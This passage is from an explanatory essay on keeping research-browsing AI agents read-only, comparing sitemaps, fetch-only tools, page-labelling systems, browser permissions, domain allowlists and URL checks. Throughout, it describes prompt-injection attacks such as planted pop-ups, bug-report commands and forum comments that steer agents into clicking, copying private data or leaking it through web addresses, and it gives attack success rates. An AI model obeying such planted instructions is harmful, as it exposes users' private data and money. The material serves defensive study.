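Method filters, too, have a gap with WebSockets, connections that some sites keep open so that the browser and server can exchange live updates. A WebSocket connection commonly starts with a GET request, but the messages that follow have no method or address of their own. Meng and colleagues leave these messages to future work because sites often encode them in private formats. A cautious operator could block WebSockets but would lose live chats and some live prices.

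### Who would write the sitemaps?

Someone has to describe each website before CELLMATE can protect its users. Meng and colleagues wrote their GitLab sitemap by hand, covering 51 project functions. GitLab was a convenient choice because its code is public and its framework already lists which function handles each type of request. Outsiders cannot see such a list for a private shop or bank, so they would have to work out its requests by using the site, and could easily miss some.

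Meng and colleagues expect websites to do the work themselves. They compare it to writing documentation for programmers, and argue that sites want to protect their customers and already maintain robots.txt and similar files. This is plausible for a company like GitLab, whose customers use automated tools every day. But Amazon currently tries to keep most agents out, so it has little reason to publish a guide to its checkout for them. Other sites may not bother, since hardly any had adopted even the much simpler file for listing passkey pages.

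Volunteers could fill some of the gaps. Meng and colleagues mention EasyList, the community that maintains filter lists for ad blockers, as a possible model. Ad blockers show that volunteers can keep up with a changing web, but missing a checkout address is more serious than missing an advertisement because it could cost someone money. Sitemaps also go out of date when a site changes its addresses. Software that automatically generates sitemaps for common web frameworks might help, but it is still only a proposal.

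Meng and colleagues accept that an incomplete or incorrect sitemap leaves users with only the protection they have today, so an order form missing from the sitemap would be a false allow. An operator with a read-only policy can be stricter and apply a method filter to unlisted requests, allowing GET and blocking POST. The sitemap would then mainly correct the filter's known errors, by permitting the price query and blocking the basket link.

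The operator also has to decide whose sitemaps to trust. A dishonest shop could list its order request under a name such as `ViewPrice`, and CELLMATE assumes that its policy writers are honest. So the operator should check any entry that would let a POST request through.

That check is not much work for a single important site. The household's operator could confirm that the request the subsidy database sends only returns records, then write one entry to permit it. The agent could then report the subsidy, while the form for claiming the grant stayed blocked.

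## Can an agent see a page and be kept from acting on it?

A method filter stops a request after the agent has pressed the button. An operator can intervene earlier by letting the agent read a page but not operate it. The simplest way is to give the agent no tools for clicking or typing. More selective designs keep those tools but disable them on parts of a page or on certain sites, so the agent can still use a search box or open a menu.

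### A fetch tool with no click function

An agent that can only search and fetch pages cannot press "Place order", even if a planted instruction has completely fooled the model. This restriction works even if the checkout page isn't recognised as one.

Some browsers for agents have separate tools for reading and writing. In *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) work with BrowserOS, an open-source browser with a built-in agent. Its read tools return a page's text or structure, while write tools such as `fill` and `type_at` enter text. An operator could give a research agent the read tools and a way to open addresses, but no tools that click or type.

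A tool's name does not always show whether it can act on a page. Docs.rs' *chrome-agent 0.15.0*, the documentation for a small browser tool, lists `read`, `text` and `screenshot` alongside `click` and `fill`. It also lists `eval`, which runs JavaScript on the page. The example for `eval` only reads the page's title, but a script can also press a button, so an operator has to remove `eval` along with `click`.

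How much the agent loses depends on the fetch tool. A basic tool downloads the HTML and ignores scripts, so it gets little from sites whose servers send a nearly empty page. A better one loads the page in a hidden browser, lets the scripts run and returns the text. Those scripts can send POST requests while the page loads. On the retailer's product page, this would recover the price that the method filter blocked, but the agent still could not change the quantity or place the order.

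The agent could not search the reviews either, because that requires typing. It cannot open anything behind a tab, a "show more" button or a lookup form unless that content has its own URL, so it cannot look up the household's subsidy.

Fetching the retailer's basket link would still add a heat pump to a basket, so the operator also needs to check the addresses the agent opens.

### A browser with no accounts

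That mistake does little harm if the basket isn't linked to anyone's account. If the operator creates a fresh browser profile for a task and deletes it afterwards, the profile has no cookies, saved passwords or stored cards, so the agent cannot use any of the user's accounts.

University of Washington researchers studied seven browsers with built-in agents and found that four gave attackers a way around the same-origin policy, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Some Agentic AI Browsers Come with Major Cybersecurity Risks*. They carried out an attack on one of the four, ChatGPT Atlas, in which a website stole information from another site embedded in it. They found the conditions for similar attacks in the other three, Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity Comet. Browsers that gave their agents fewer permissions were generally safer. David Kohlbrenner, one of the senior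 researchers, advises against trusting these agents in a browser that holds the user's credentials.

A fresh profile doesn't prevent actions open to any visitor. The agent can still create an account, send an enquiry or comment as a guest, and it can enter any personal details the user included in the task. The agent also loses access to subscriber-only articles, members' forums and prices that shops show only to customers.

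A fetch tool and a fresh profile together cover most of the policy without relying on a model's judgement. The finer designs are mainly useful for interactive pages that a fetch tool cannot read.

### AC4A's covered buttons

*AC4A*, the permission system that covered the delete buttons on a game's history page, uses a configuration file for each web page that identifies elements by CSS selector and lists the permission each one requires. A permission combines an action, usually read, write or create, with its target, such as the calendar for June 2026. The system covers every listed element for which the agent lacks permission, and checks again whenever the page or the permissions change. CELLMATE's sitemaps do a similar job for requests.

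The approach also works on large commercial sites. In Outlook's web calendar, an agent with permission to read June 2026 saw that month, but July and the button for saving an event remained covered. On Expedia, permission to read flights uncovered the flight search and its results, but the agent could not book a flight until the user granted permission to create a booking for that flight. Treating search as reading suits a research agent, because an operator could list the subsidy lookup as a read and leave the application form covered.

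These files need the same upkeep as sitemaps, but people outside the company that runs a site can write them. The Outlook file, for example, needed no help from Microsoft. Some sites randomise the names of their page elements to deter scraping, so the Outlook file identifies certain buttons by their text, such as "Save", and those rules work only in English.

AC4A leaves unlisted elements uncovered, which is a more serious problem for a read-only policy. If a shop adds a "Buy now" button, the agent can use it until somebody updates the file. An operator could reverse this default by covering every button and field that the file doesn't list as a read.

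*AC4A* gives worked examples on the game, Outlook, Expedia and a payment wallet, but it doesn't report attack success rates, task completion rates or delay. The browser agent in these examples operates the page through code that simulates a mouse and keyboard. The examples don't show whether the agent could reach a covered button with the keyboard.

### Prismata's labels

*Prismata* (Villa and Tan, 2026) tries to avoid writing a file for every page by having language models label each page as the agent visits it. The labels depend partly on who wrote each part of the page. A product page may contain the shop's buttons, customers' reviews and an advertiser's banner, and only the buttons come from the site's developer.

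The system relies on the fact that a browser arranges a page as a tree. A reply button, for example, might sit inside a review, which sits inside a reviews section. Prismata processes this tree before the agent sees the page:

1. One model reads the user's task, without the page, and decides whose content the task requires. Cancelling a subscription requires no reviews or advertisements, so Prismata removes both.
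2. For each button, link and field, a model sees the task, the element's own text and the elements that enclose it. It decides whether the task requires that control.
3. A model also works down the tree from the top and labels each element as the work of the site's developer, a user, a hosted business such as a marketplace seller, or an outside party such as an advertiser. It doesn't see what is inside an element until it has labelled that element. If a heading such as "Reviews" shows that user content follows, everything below gets the same label unread.
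4. Ordinary code applies the stricter result from steps 2 and 3. It removes content that the task doesn't require, makes other outside content read-only and rejects any attempt to use a disabled element.

The process repeats after every action. The models that write the labels get restricted views of the page, which are meant to stop planted text from influencing them. For example, the model judging the account settings button never sees a malicious review, because the review doesn't enclose that button.

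Villa and Tan tested how often this separation would hold on 5,664 saved pages, half from popular public sites and half from records of browsing tasks. They used language models to help identify 90,408 instances of outside content. Only 1,086 of these (1.2%) contained something an agent could click or fill in, and a heading or other cue came first in all but 94 of those.

They argue that the real gap is even smaller, because 79 of the 94 cases were links, and opening a link on a well-built site should not change anything. But some sites use links for actions, as users of Google's Web Accelerator discovered, so the safer figure is 94, which is still only about 0.1% of the sample.

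### How well Prismata worked

Villa and Tan ran their main test on WebArena, a set of realistic test websites that includes a shop, a forum and a copy of GitLab. They added pop-ups designed to make an agent click. One kind offered a shortcut, another claimed the task was complete, and the third told the agent to ignore its instructions. The agent ran on GPT-5.4-mini, and the figures are averages of three runs.

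| Condition | Attacks that succeeded, without and with Prismata | Tasks completed, without and with Prismata |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | 29.9% → 26.6% |
| Shortcut | 63.9% → 2.1% | 11.2% → 24.4% |
| Fake completion | 92.5% → 0.0% | 2.3% → 24.8% |
| Ignore instructions | 100.0% → 0.0% | 0.0% → 19.9% |

Prismata cut the average attack success rate from 85.5% to 0.7%. In further tests on 20 tasks with attacks adapted to the defence, it cut success rates from 65–100% to zero. A test with attacks from the WASP benchmark provides little evidence of its effect, since at most one of 21 attacks succeeded in any setting even without Prismata.

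The pop-ups imitate advertisements, which few tasks require, so Prismata could often remove them. A planted instruction in a forum post that the agent has to read is harder. Prismata would leave the post readable and rely on having disabled the controls the instruction tells the agent to use. An attack also counted as successful if the agent merely clicked or filled in planted content, so the rates don't measure how many attacks would have ended in a purchase or a leak.

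Without an attack, the agent completed 3.3 percentage points fewer tasks with Prismata, losing about one in nine of those it would otherwise have finished. Prismata also added time. In a comparison on 20 tasks, the agent's own model requests took about 1,650 seconds without Prismata and 1,780 with it, and the labelling models took another 2,350. Some requests run at the same time, so the user's wait may be shorter than the total. The estimated cost rose from $1.11 to $1.62, assuming that the system reuses labels when a page structure recurs.

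An expert spent about 20 hours marking 20 pages by hand to check GPT-5.4-nano's labels. The expert would have allowed 98.7% of the elements that the model's labels left available to the agent. The labels also blocked about 17% of the elements that the expert would have allowed. Most errors would therefore be wrongly blocked elements, but Villa and Tan acknowledge that one wrong label on an important button could let an attack through.

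Prismata would need some changes for research. If a forum thread is read-only, the agent can read a link posted there by a member but cannot click it, even though researchers often find sources through such links. The element check also doesn't cover navigation actions, which have no target on the page, so an agent that can open addresses directly can still follow the link. The operator then has to check those addresses separately.

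### Read-only sites in Chrome

Google has designed a coarser separation for the agent in Chrome. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes Agent Origin Sets, two lists of origins that the browser keeps for each session. The agent can read pages from read-only origins, and can also click and type on read-writable ones. If a page contains a frame from an origin on neither list, such as an advertiser's, the model doesn't see its contents.

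A separate gating function determines which origins are relevant to the task. It has no access to untrusted web content, so an instruction planted in a page cannot directly cause it to add a site. When the agent tries to visit a new origin, a model checks whether the site is relevant.

The first version tracked only the read-writable set, so it had no separate status for sites that the agent could read but not operate. Google launched the agent, called auto browse, on 28 January 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Google Chrome’s AI Agent Can Now Browse Web on Behalf of Users* (2026). In August, Berschadski's *Future Mode Part 2* (2026) again described limiting the agent to origins relevant to the task but did not mention a read-only set, so it doesn't confirm that Google has released that part of the design.

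Even the full design would be too coarse for some research. A shop's product pages and checkout often share an origin. Making that origin read-only stops the agent from buying anything, but also from using the search box. If the origin is read-writable, the agent can use both the search box and the basket, so Chrome has to rely on other protections, such as asking the user to confirm a purchase.

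Google's engineers have since proposed permissions that would also apply to outside agents. Infobae's *Google prepara nuevas restricciones para frenar a los agentes de IA* (2026) reported in November that they plan a prototype extending WebDriver BiDi, a protocol through which programs control a browser. The protocol currently gives such a program the browser's complete trust, according to Coluna da Manhã's *Google busca limitar el uso de IA en Chrome por posibles riesgos*. Under the proposal, an agent would start with no permissions, and a list would specify which pages it could visit and which commands it could use, either across the browser or in a single tab.

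TecnoAndroid's *Chrome studia permessi per agenti AI* explains that visiting a site and interacting with it would be separate permissions. The browser would enforce them even if the agent treated an action as authorised. An operator could let an agent open any public page but block every click and keystroke. The agent could then do about as much as one with a fetch tool, but the limit would no longer depend on the agent's developer.

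The proposal has no release date. Like Agent Origin Sets, it has difficulty telling individual buttons apart. Infobae notes that once an agent has permission to click on a page, the browser might not distinguish a button that moves to the next step from one that deletes something.

### Prisma Browser's read-only pages

Companies can already buy a browser with a read-only setting for web pages. Palo Alto Networks' *Read-only Webpages* describes this setting in the company's Prisma Browser. An administrator chooses the pages, and people can then read them and download files but cannot enter information in editable fields. The setting also disables the browser's developer tools, which people could otherwise use to change the page.

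The documentation describes limits on human users, and the setting has weaknesses as a control on agents. It works on standard HTML elements such as forms, but a web application can still respond to keystrokes, pasted text and mouse clicks through its own scripts. Palo Alto Networks says the setting doesn't work in Google Docs, for example. A research agent in an employee's browser might therefore be unable to fill in a simple contact form but still able to edit a shared document.

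Blocking text entry doesn't necessarily block actions either, since an order may take only a click if the shop has the customer's address and card on file. To prevent this, the administrator would also need to use a logged-out browser and leave off the option that exempts username and password fields from the block.

### Typing from one site into another

An agent that can type may also copy information between sites. Wang and colleagues tested this with SOPBench, a benchmark made mostly of synthetic pages. It pairs ten kinds of page that hold private information, such as a bank account or a pharmacy order, with five places where an agent might write: X, Discord, GitHub, Reddit and Google Forms. The agent first does a harmless task on the private page, then another on the page where it might write. An attacker has planted a request for the private information on that second page.

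The results varied greatly with the destination. Under handwritten attacks, BrowserOS running GPT-5.4 copied the requested data from a personnel portal to Reddit in 3% of runs. When the destination was a Google Form, it did so in every run for nine of the ten kinds of private page. Even without an attacker, the agent copied the private data every time when the second page displayed the private one in a frame and the user asked for a written summary of everything visible. It never did so when it visited the two pages separately and neither contained planted text.

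A fresh profile removes most of this private information, and an agent with only a fetch tool has no text box to type it into. For agents that need to type, Wang and colleagues built SOPGuard, a defence that labels everything the agent reads with its origin. When the agent writes something new, such as a summary, the agent's model identifies which earlier material the text draws on, and the text inherits that material's labels. Before the agent types, SOPGuard compares the labels with the current site's origin. If they differ, it pauses and asks the user to approve or deny the typing.

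SOPGuard reduced violations on SOPBench to zero. Across four benchmarks, tasks took 2.07% to 5.79% longer with SOPGuard, and it had no statistically detectable effect on how well the agent did them, though each comparison had only five runs. GPT-5.4 and o3 traced the origins of text accurately, scoring at least 0.955 out of 1 for overlap with the correct set of sites.

Detecting the planted text was less reliable. None of the five detectors that Wang and colleagues tested had both few misses and few false alarms. One, WebSentinel, missed at most 1% of the contaminated pages on each site but flagged 6% to 44% of the clean ones.

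SOPGuard would often interrupt research, because comparing sources means carrying information between sites. If the heat-pump agent read a model number on the manufacturer's page and typed it into five retailers' search boxes, the user would have to approve five harmless actions. Users who get used to approving harmless actions may approve a harmful one. An operator could exempt search boxes, but a hostile site could then collect private information through its own search box.

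### The designs compared

The table shows how each design would work for a research agent.

| Design | What it blocks | Who writes the rule | What breaks | Does it depend on a model's judgement? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch-only tool | All clicking and typing | Operator, once | Lookups and content behind buttons | No |
| Fresh profile | Use of the user's existing accounts | Operator, once | Subscriber and account pages | No |
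| AC4A | Listed elements for which the agent has no permission | Site developer or volunteers, for each page | Rules fail when pages change; unlisted buttons stay usable | No, if people write the rules and grant the permissions |
| Prismata | Controls and content that the task doesn't require | Models, as the agent browses | Links in posts; some ordinary tasks | Yes for the labels; fixed code enforces them |
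| Chrome's Agent Origin Sets (full design) | Unrelated sites; clicking and typing on read-only sites | A gating function, for each task | Search boxes on read-only sites | Yes, when it checks new sites |
| Chrome's proposed permissions | Pages and commands that nobody has approved | User or browser | Search boxes, if typing is off | No, if people set the permissions |
| Prisma Browser | Text entry in standard fields | Company administrator | Search boxes; the block fails on Google Docs | No |
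| SOPGuard | Typing text from another site without approval | Fixed rule, with the user deciding each case | Frequent interruptions when comparing sites | Yes, to trace where text came from |

Avoiding model judgement makes it harder for an operator to allow the subsidy database lookup while blocking the claim form. The fetch tool and Prisma Browser both block the lookup, as would Chrome's proposed permissions with typing switched off. Agent Origin Sets would allow it only by making the whole site writable, including the claim form. AC4A can separate the two forms without using a model, but only after somebody has written a file for that page. Prismata could allow the lookup on a first visit, provided that its model correctly identifies that the household's question requires the "Check" button and not the button that submits a claim.

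## How does a page-type rule compare with a hand-kept list of domains?

A domain allowlist needs neither a model to judge pages nor a file describing each one.

### What a list does well

Checking a domain against a hand-kept list takes one text comparison and always gives the same answer. The operator has no classifier to train or test, and anyone can read the whole policy.

The Amazon Web Services (AWS) guide *Control where your AI agents can browse with Chrome enterprise policies* (2026) sets up an agent that researches AWS documentation. One browser setting blocks every address, and a second allows three patterns covering AWS's own domains. The agent can open the documentation, but if it tries Wikipedia, it gets an error page and has to continue with the pages it can reach. A company's security team can enforce these settings in every session, so they don't depend on the agent's prompt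 or the developers who write it.

A firewall can apply a list too, as AWS's *Control which domains your AI agents can access* explains. When a browser opens an HTTPS connection, it normally sends the site's domain name unencrypted. The firewall drops the connection if that name isn't on the list. Unlike a method filter, it doesn't have to decrypt anything. It also logs blocked attempts, and companies in regulated industries need those logs for their audits. An auditor can compare such a log with the list line by line, but would find it much harder to check why a classifier gave a form a 97% chance of being a search box.

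A list also keeps the agent away from hostile sites that nobody has heard of, which is Vardanyan's main reason for recommending one. In his example, an agent that copies customer records into Salesforce can reach only the customer database and Salesforce. Even if the model follows a planted instruction, the agent cannot visit an attacker's site or send data to an attacker's server. A page-type rule does not limit which sites the agent can reach, and an attacker's page may look like any other reading page.

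In an example from OpenAI's Codex documentation, a planted bug report contains a command that sends data to httpbin.org. Codex's preset domain list would stop the leak even if the user allowed POST requests, because httpbin.org isn't on the list.

Operators can also use domain lists to control source quality. AWS's *Domain and publish date filters for Web Search on AgentCore* gives the example of a financial-services agent that should not base its answers on an unvetted blog. A page-type rule does not help here, because unreliable blogs are also reading pages.

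### Lists in current products

Vardanyan's advice for research agents combines a domain list with a simple page-type rule, a ban on page elements labelled "send", "post" or "delete". He did not compare agents with and without a list. The benchmark he reports measures how many browser challenges his agent could complete, not how well it resisted attacks.

AWS added domain lists to its web search tool for agents in August 2026. According to AWS's *Web Search in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore adds domain and published date filtering* (2026), a developer can give each search a list of up to 100 permitted domains and another of up to 100 excluded ones. Administrators can set an allowlist for a whole gateway, the shared connection through which agents reach their tools. AWS recommends these controls for regulated industries and research.

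Codex users who turn on internet access can write their own list of allowed domains, allow every domain or choose a preset called "Common dependencies". In May 2026, the preset contained 71 domains, mostly sites where programmers download software. A list suits programming because most projects get their software from the same few places, but OpenAI warns that finding the right domains may take "some trial and error".

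A sample design in AWS's *Network architecture* makes the trial and error safer. It starts with a short list for every agent, including GitHub and two large software libraries, and adds the domains each project needs. In observation mode, the firewall logs requests for unlisted domains without blocking them, so the operator can see what a list would break before enforcing it. This works best when an agent repeats similar tasks, because the log from a question about heat pumps would be little help in choosing sites for a question about pensions.

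### Sites that nobody listed

The operator has to write the list before the agent starts, but finding the right sites is often part of the research. For heat pumps, an operator might think of the large manufacturers and the government's energy site, but probably not of a local installer that publishes its prices or a university laboratory that has measured the noise of 20 models. An agent confined to the list would still produce an answer, and the household might never learn that those sources were left out.

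OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) raises a similar objection. People use many sites besides the most popular ones, so a strict list can lead to frequent warnings and false alarms, which users may learn to click through without thinking. Vardanyan, who favours lists, describes the same problem with agents that keep asking for approval. An operator can avoid it by refusing unlisted sites without asking, but then the agent can't read those sites' pages.

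To prevent leaks through web addresses, OpenAI chose to check whether the exact address was already public instead of whether the domain was trusted. It objects that lists of trusted domains cause false alarms, but gives no figures for how often. The objection is still stronger for research than for most uses of an agent, because research involves more unfamiliar sites.

Listed sites can also depend on unlisted ones. AWS notes that its documentation uses files from awsstatic.com and cloudfront.net, and that some pages may not display fully until the operator adds those domains. But cloudfront.net also delivers files for many other AWS customers, so adding it allows much more than documentation.

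### One domain, many kinds of page

Codex's preset includes github.com, where an agent can read code and documentation but also create an account, comment on a stranger's project or propose a change to it. A list that included GitHub would have permitted both the attempted attack that the UK AI Security Institute reported and the disclosure by OpenAI's internal model.

GitHub also contains text that anyone can post. The bug report with the planted command is a GitHub page, so the preset would let Codex read the command even though it blocks the server meant to receive the data. An attacker could instead tell the agent to post the data in a GitHub comment, which the list would allow.

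Some domain entries cover even more. AWS warns that allowing `.amazonaws.com` permits access to public storage and programs that it hosts for customers. An attacker could become a customer and receive stolen data at an address the list allows.

Research on website security suggests that this problem is common. Websites can use a Content Security Policy (CSP) to tell browsers which domains may supply scripts. Spagnuolo and Janc (2016), in *CSP Is Dead, Long Live CSP!*, examined 26,011 distinct policies. Of the 15 domains most often listed as script sources, 14 had at least one address an attacker could use to bypass the policy. As a result, attackers could bypass the script lists in about 76% of the policies.

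These figures show that popular domains are often too large and varied to approve as a whole. They don't measure how often a list would fail to restrain an agent, because a CSP controls which scripts run on a page. Spagnuolo and Janc recommend that sites stop relying on lists of domains and instead approve individual scripts with one-time codes. A page-type rule similarly applies to something smaller than a domain, the individual page.

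OpenAI also points out that a link can start on a trusted domain and redirect the browser to another site. This gets past software that checks only the first address. A firewall that checks every connection would also check the second domain, but it would block harmless redirects to unlisted sites too. AWS's firewall relies on the domain name that the connecting software declares, so software that declares a false name could get past it. AWS suggests adding checks on domain lookups and IP addresses.

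### How lists age

Few studies have measured how well companies maintain lists for agents, but researchers have studied two older kinds of list. In *Complex Security Policy*, Roth, Barron and colleagues used archived copies of 10,000 popular websites to track changes in their Content Security Policies (CSPs) from 2012 to 2018. Over 13% of the sites that tried to control scripts had listed domains that had expired, contained obvious typos or pointed to private network addresses. An attacker can register an expired domain and inherit its place on the list.

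Many sites updated their lists of allowed sources for months and then gave up. Of 449 sites that tested a content-control policy in report-only mode, 251 never enforced one. These sites only had to list the sources that their own pages used, whereas the operator of a research agent has the harder task of predicting which of other people's sites will be useful.

Codex's preset still includes rubyforge.org, the address of a code-hosting service that closed in 2014, although OpenAI says it will keep the preset up to date.

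EasyList, the volunteer-run list that many ad blockers use, shows how much work a large shared list can take to maintain. *Who Filters the Filters* (Snyder, Vastel and Livshits, 2018) found that its volunteers had added 124,615 rules in nine years and removed 52,146. The five most active contributors made about 77% of the changes. During a 74-day test, the list gained an average of 29.8 blocking and exception rules a day.

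When Snyder and colleagues applied the list to 10,000 websites, about 90% of the blocking and exception rules never matched a request. Half of the rules that volunteers removed had been on the list for more than 3.8 years. An unused rule in an ad blocker mainly wastes computing time, but an unused allowlist entry is riskier because it still permits access to a site that nobody is checking.

In *Errors, Misunderstandings, and Attacks* (2019), Alrizah, Zhu and colleagues found that more than half of the EasyList errors that blocked legitimate content lasted over a month before anyone reported them. Once an error was reported, the editors took an average of 2.09 days to publish a correction. The reporting delay weakens Saltzer and Schroeder's argument that people soon notice when a system wrongly denies access. EasyList was running on more than 173 million devices in January 2019, and a company's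 private list would have far fewer people looking for errors. The user of a research agent sees only the finished answer, so the software should report every page it refused.

EasyList differs from a domain allowlist in that it blocks instead of allowing, many of its rules match parts of addresses, and some advertisers try to evade it. An allowlist may therefore need a different amount of upkeep, but its errors would probably also be found slowly.

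Page-type rules need maintenance too. Snyder and colleagues found 73 addresses where advertisers had removed words, such as "ad", that triggered a rule. A hostile shop could likewise remove "checkout" from its addresses to avoid a rule that looks for that word. But a page-type rule that recognises card fields can work on thousands of shops, including new ones, while an allowlist needs an entry for each shop.

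### Web categories

Commercial web filters save operators from writing the list themselves. In January 2026, AWS added predefined categories to its firewall, including social media, streaming sites and generative AI services (AWS, 2026). An administrator can block a whole category with one rule, and the supplier decides which sites belong in it, so the filter can cover sites the administrator has never heard of.

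However, these categories describe a site's subject or service, not what each page is for. Blocking social media would prevent an agent from reading discussions as well as posting. A shopping category would include both the retailer's product page and its checkout, and a government category would include both the subsidy lookup and the claim form.

Categories are more useful for blocking sites the agent has no reason to visit. AWS also offers managed firewall rules that block domains known to distribute malware or control networks of infected computers. A research agent would lose little from these rules, though they cannot stop a hostile site that the supplier has not yet identified.

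### Twelve addresses for the heat-pump agent

This invented example shows how the controls differ. The agent attempts one step at each of 12 addresses. The operator has listed four domains, belonging to a manufacturer, a large retailer, the government's energy department and a newspaper. The page-type rule is the simple classifier that checked the six heat-pump pages earlier. In the last column, the agent may take a step only if both controls allow it.

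| Address and attempted step | Correct decision | Domain list | Page-type rule | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer (listed): read specifications | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| Retailer (listed): read product page | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| Retailer (listed): place order at checkout | Refuse | **False allow** | Refuse | Refuse |
| Government (listed): look up subsidy | Allow | Allow | **False deny** | **False deny** |
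| Government (listed): submit grant claim | Refuse | **False allow** | Refuse | Refuse |
| Newspaper (listed): create account | Refuse | **False allow** | Refuse | Refuse |
| Forum (unlisted): read thread on running costs | Allow | **False deny** | Allow | **False deny** |
| Forum (unlisted): post reply | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Installer (unlisted): read prices | Allow | **False deny** | Allow | **False deny** |
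| Installer (unlisted): send enquiry | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| University (unlisted): read noise measurements | Allow | **False deny** | Allow | **False deny** |
| German shop (unlisted): open a link that adds a pump to the basket | Refuse | Refuse | **False allow** | Refuse |
| **Total errors** | | 3 false allows, 3 false denies | 1 false allow, 1 false deny | 0 false allows, 4 false denies |

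The list has three false allows because it permits everything on the four domains, including the order. Its three false denies are all useful sources that the operator didn't think of. The page-type rule still doesn't classify the subsidy lookup as a search, and it misses the basket link, whose label is in German.

Using both controls is stricter than using either alone because the agent can take a step only if both allow it, so a mistaken refusal by either one blocks a harmless step. In this example, the list blocks the German shop's basket link and the page-type rule blocks the other three unwanted actions, but together they also block four of the six harmless reads. Unwanted actions can still get through when both controls allow them, as would have happened with the basket link if the operator had listed the German shop.

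If the operator used only a list and added the forum, the installer and the university to it, the three false denies would disappear, but the agent could then post a reply and send an enquiry, raising the false allows from three to five. Combining the longer list with the page-type rule would produce no false allows and only one false deny. This is the best result of all, but the operator would need to know about all three sites in advance.

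The totals also depend on how serious each error is. Let *A* be the harm from a false allow and *R* the loss from a false deny, as before. With the original four-domain list, the total is *A* + *R* for the page-type rule and 4*R* for the combination, so the combination is better only if *A* is more than three times *R*. The harm from a real purchase would easily exceed that, but the harm from adding a pump to an anonymous basket, in a browser that the operator will soon delete, probably would not. The table also omits leaks to hostile sites, which the page-type rule may permit and the list would often prevent.

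### Choosing between them

A domain list suits an agent that does a narrow task with known sources, such as answering questions from one company's documentation. The operator can list every site the agent needs, and an attempt to visit any other site is a useful warning that something has gone wrong. If the agent only reads, the operator should also add a page-type rule, which has little downside on a few familiar sites and blocks actions that the list would allow.

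The combination is also better if the agent handles confidential material. A bank might let an agent read company reports on a dozen regulators' websites while blocking every form except search. The agent would miss some sources, but the bank's staff could search for those themselves.

For an open question like the household's, the page-type rule is the better main control because the agent can read the installer's prices and the university's measurements without anyone approving those sites first. The agent should run in a fresh browser with no private files, since the rule does not keep it away from hostile pages. A blocklist of known malicious domains would add some protection without limiting the research much.

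An organisation can also divide the work between agents. Vardanyan suggests giving specialised agents only the access they need. An agent researching people on LinkedIn, for example, could use LinkedIn and public search but not email or internal files. One agent could read the open web under a page-type rule, without any accounts, while another works with the organisation's private systems and can reach only a short list of domains. The organisation would still have to check what passes between them, because the first agent could copy an instruction planted on a web page into its notes to the second.

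## What harm can an agent do while it only reads?

An agent that never logs in, pays, submits a form or posts could still do harm. It could leak its user's private information through the addresses it requests or the links it chooses. It could also repeat a false claim it read, or open a file that someone meant to keep private.

### Private data in a web address

A web address can carry private data to the site that receives it, and websites commonly log the addresses that visitors request. In an example OpenAI published in January 2026, an attacker plants an instruction for the agent to open an address on the attacker's site with private data added to the end, such as the user's email address or the title of a document. The page can be empty, because the attacker only has to read the server's log.

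The user may never notice, because the agent's software can request an address in the background, such as when it loads an image or previews a link, and the agent can leave the private data out of its answer.

A household's agent might know a postcode, an income and a medical reason for keeping the house warm. A comment in a forum thread could instruct it to fetch a "running-cost calculator" with those details in the address, which would send them to whoever runs the site. The page would look like one meant for reading, and a filter on HTTP methods would allow the GET request. A ban on writing prevents leaks through forms and comments but not through addresses, so the operator has to add a check on those.

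The weakness is older than research agents. A security researcher reported a version of it to OpenAI in early 2023, according to *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a post on the researcher's blog, Embrace The Red. Microsoft fixed the same problem in Bing Chat that May by generally preventing the chat from loading images. OpenAI added a first check in December 2023 and strengthened it around August 2025, after the researcher found ways around it.

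### OpenAI's index of public addresses

As an alternative to a list of trusted domains, OpenAI uses an index of addresses that are already public. An address that appeared on the web independently of a user's conversation is much less likely to contain that user's secrets. A crawler builds the index by scanning public pages, as a search engine does, and has no access to conversations, accounts or personal data.

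The software looks up each address before the agent loads it automatically:

- If the address matches one in the index, the agent loads the page or image without interruption.
- If there is no match, the software treats the address as unverified. It either tells the agent to try a different website or warns the user that the link may include information from the conversation. In the second case, the agent can open the link only if the user chooses to go ahead.

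According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), the mechanism, called Safe Url, covers searches and page visits in Deep Research, OpenAI's research agent. OpenAI also says, without giving figures, that most of the attacks it knows of fail earlier because the model refuses to send the data.

Checking the whole address works better here than approving a domain. An attacker's homepage may well be in the index, but the same address with the household's income added to the end will not be. But many websites create a new address for each search. If the agent searches the forum for how noisy a particular model is at night, the software may find no match and block a harmless read.

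OpenAI claims only that the check prevents the agent from quietly leaking user-specific data through the web address itself. The check does not guarantee that a page is trustworthy or free of harmful instructions, that a site won't try to manipulate the user, or that browsing is safe in every other way.

Embrace The Red points out that an agent can still leak a little information through its choice of which indexed addresses to open. The post suggests making such leaks harder by storing responses for a few minutes or preventing the agent from opening the same address twice in a session. It also notes that the check works only where developers have installed it, and that OpenAI's Mac and iPhone apps once lacked it.

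### Chrome's check and Lockdown Mode

Google has built a similar check into Chrome's agent. Parker explains that an address written by the model could contain private information, so Chrome restricts such addresses to known, public ones. Fixed code applies this restriction, so it holds even if a planted instruction has fooled the model. Parker doesn't describe how Chrome decides whether an address is public.

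OpenAI offers a stricter setting called Lockdown Mode, which lets ChatGPT browse only cached pages, copies that OpenAI has already stored (*Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*, 2026). No live request leaves OpenAI's network, so browsing sends nothing to an attacker's server. The setting also switches off Deep Research and Agent Mode, in which ChatGPT carries out tasks in a browser.

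Lockdown Mode launched on 13 February 2026 for organisations on the Enterprise, Edu, Healthcare and Teachers plans. OpenAI began extending it to personal accounts and self-serve Business accounts on 4 June. In December, OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode* listed it as available to eligible personal accounts, self-serve Business accounts and supported managed workspaces, depending on the rollout stage and the administrator's settings. Users have to sign in and turn it on, and they can turn it off for a single chat.

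Lockdown Mode's protection is incomplete. It does not change Codex's network access, and in a managed workspace it does not automatically disable every connected app, so data could leave through a connected app. An instruction planted in a cached page or an uploaded file can still distort the answer.

Cached browsing seriously limits research because search results may be missing or out of date. An agent comparing heat pumps, for example, could rank the wrong model first because it used a price from last spring. Cached browsing is better suited to questions whose answers rarely change, or to users with unusually sensitive data. OpenAI says most people don't need the setting.

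### What an agent's choices reveal

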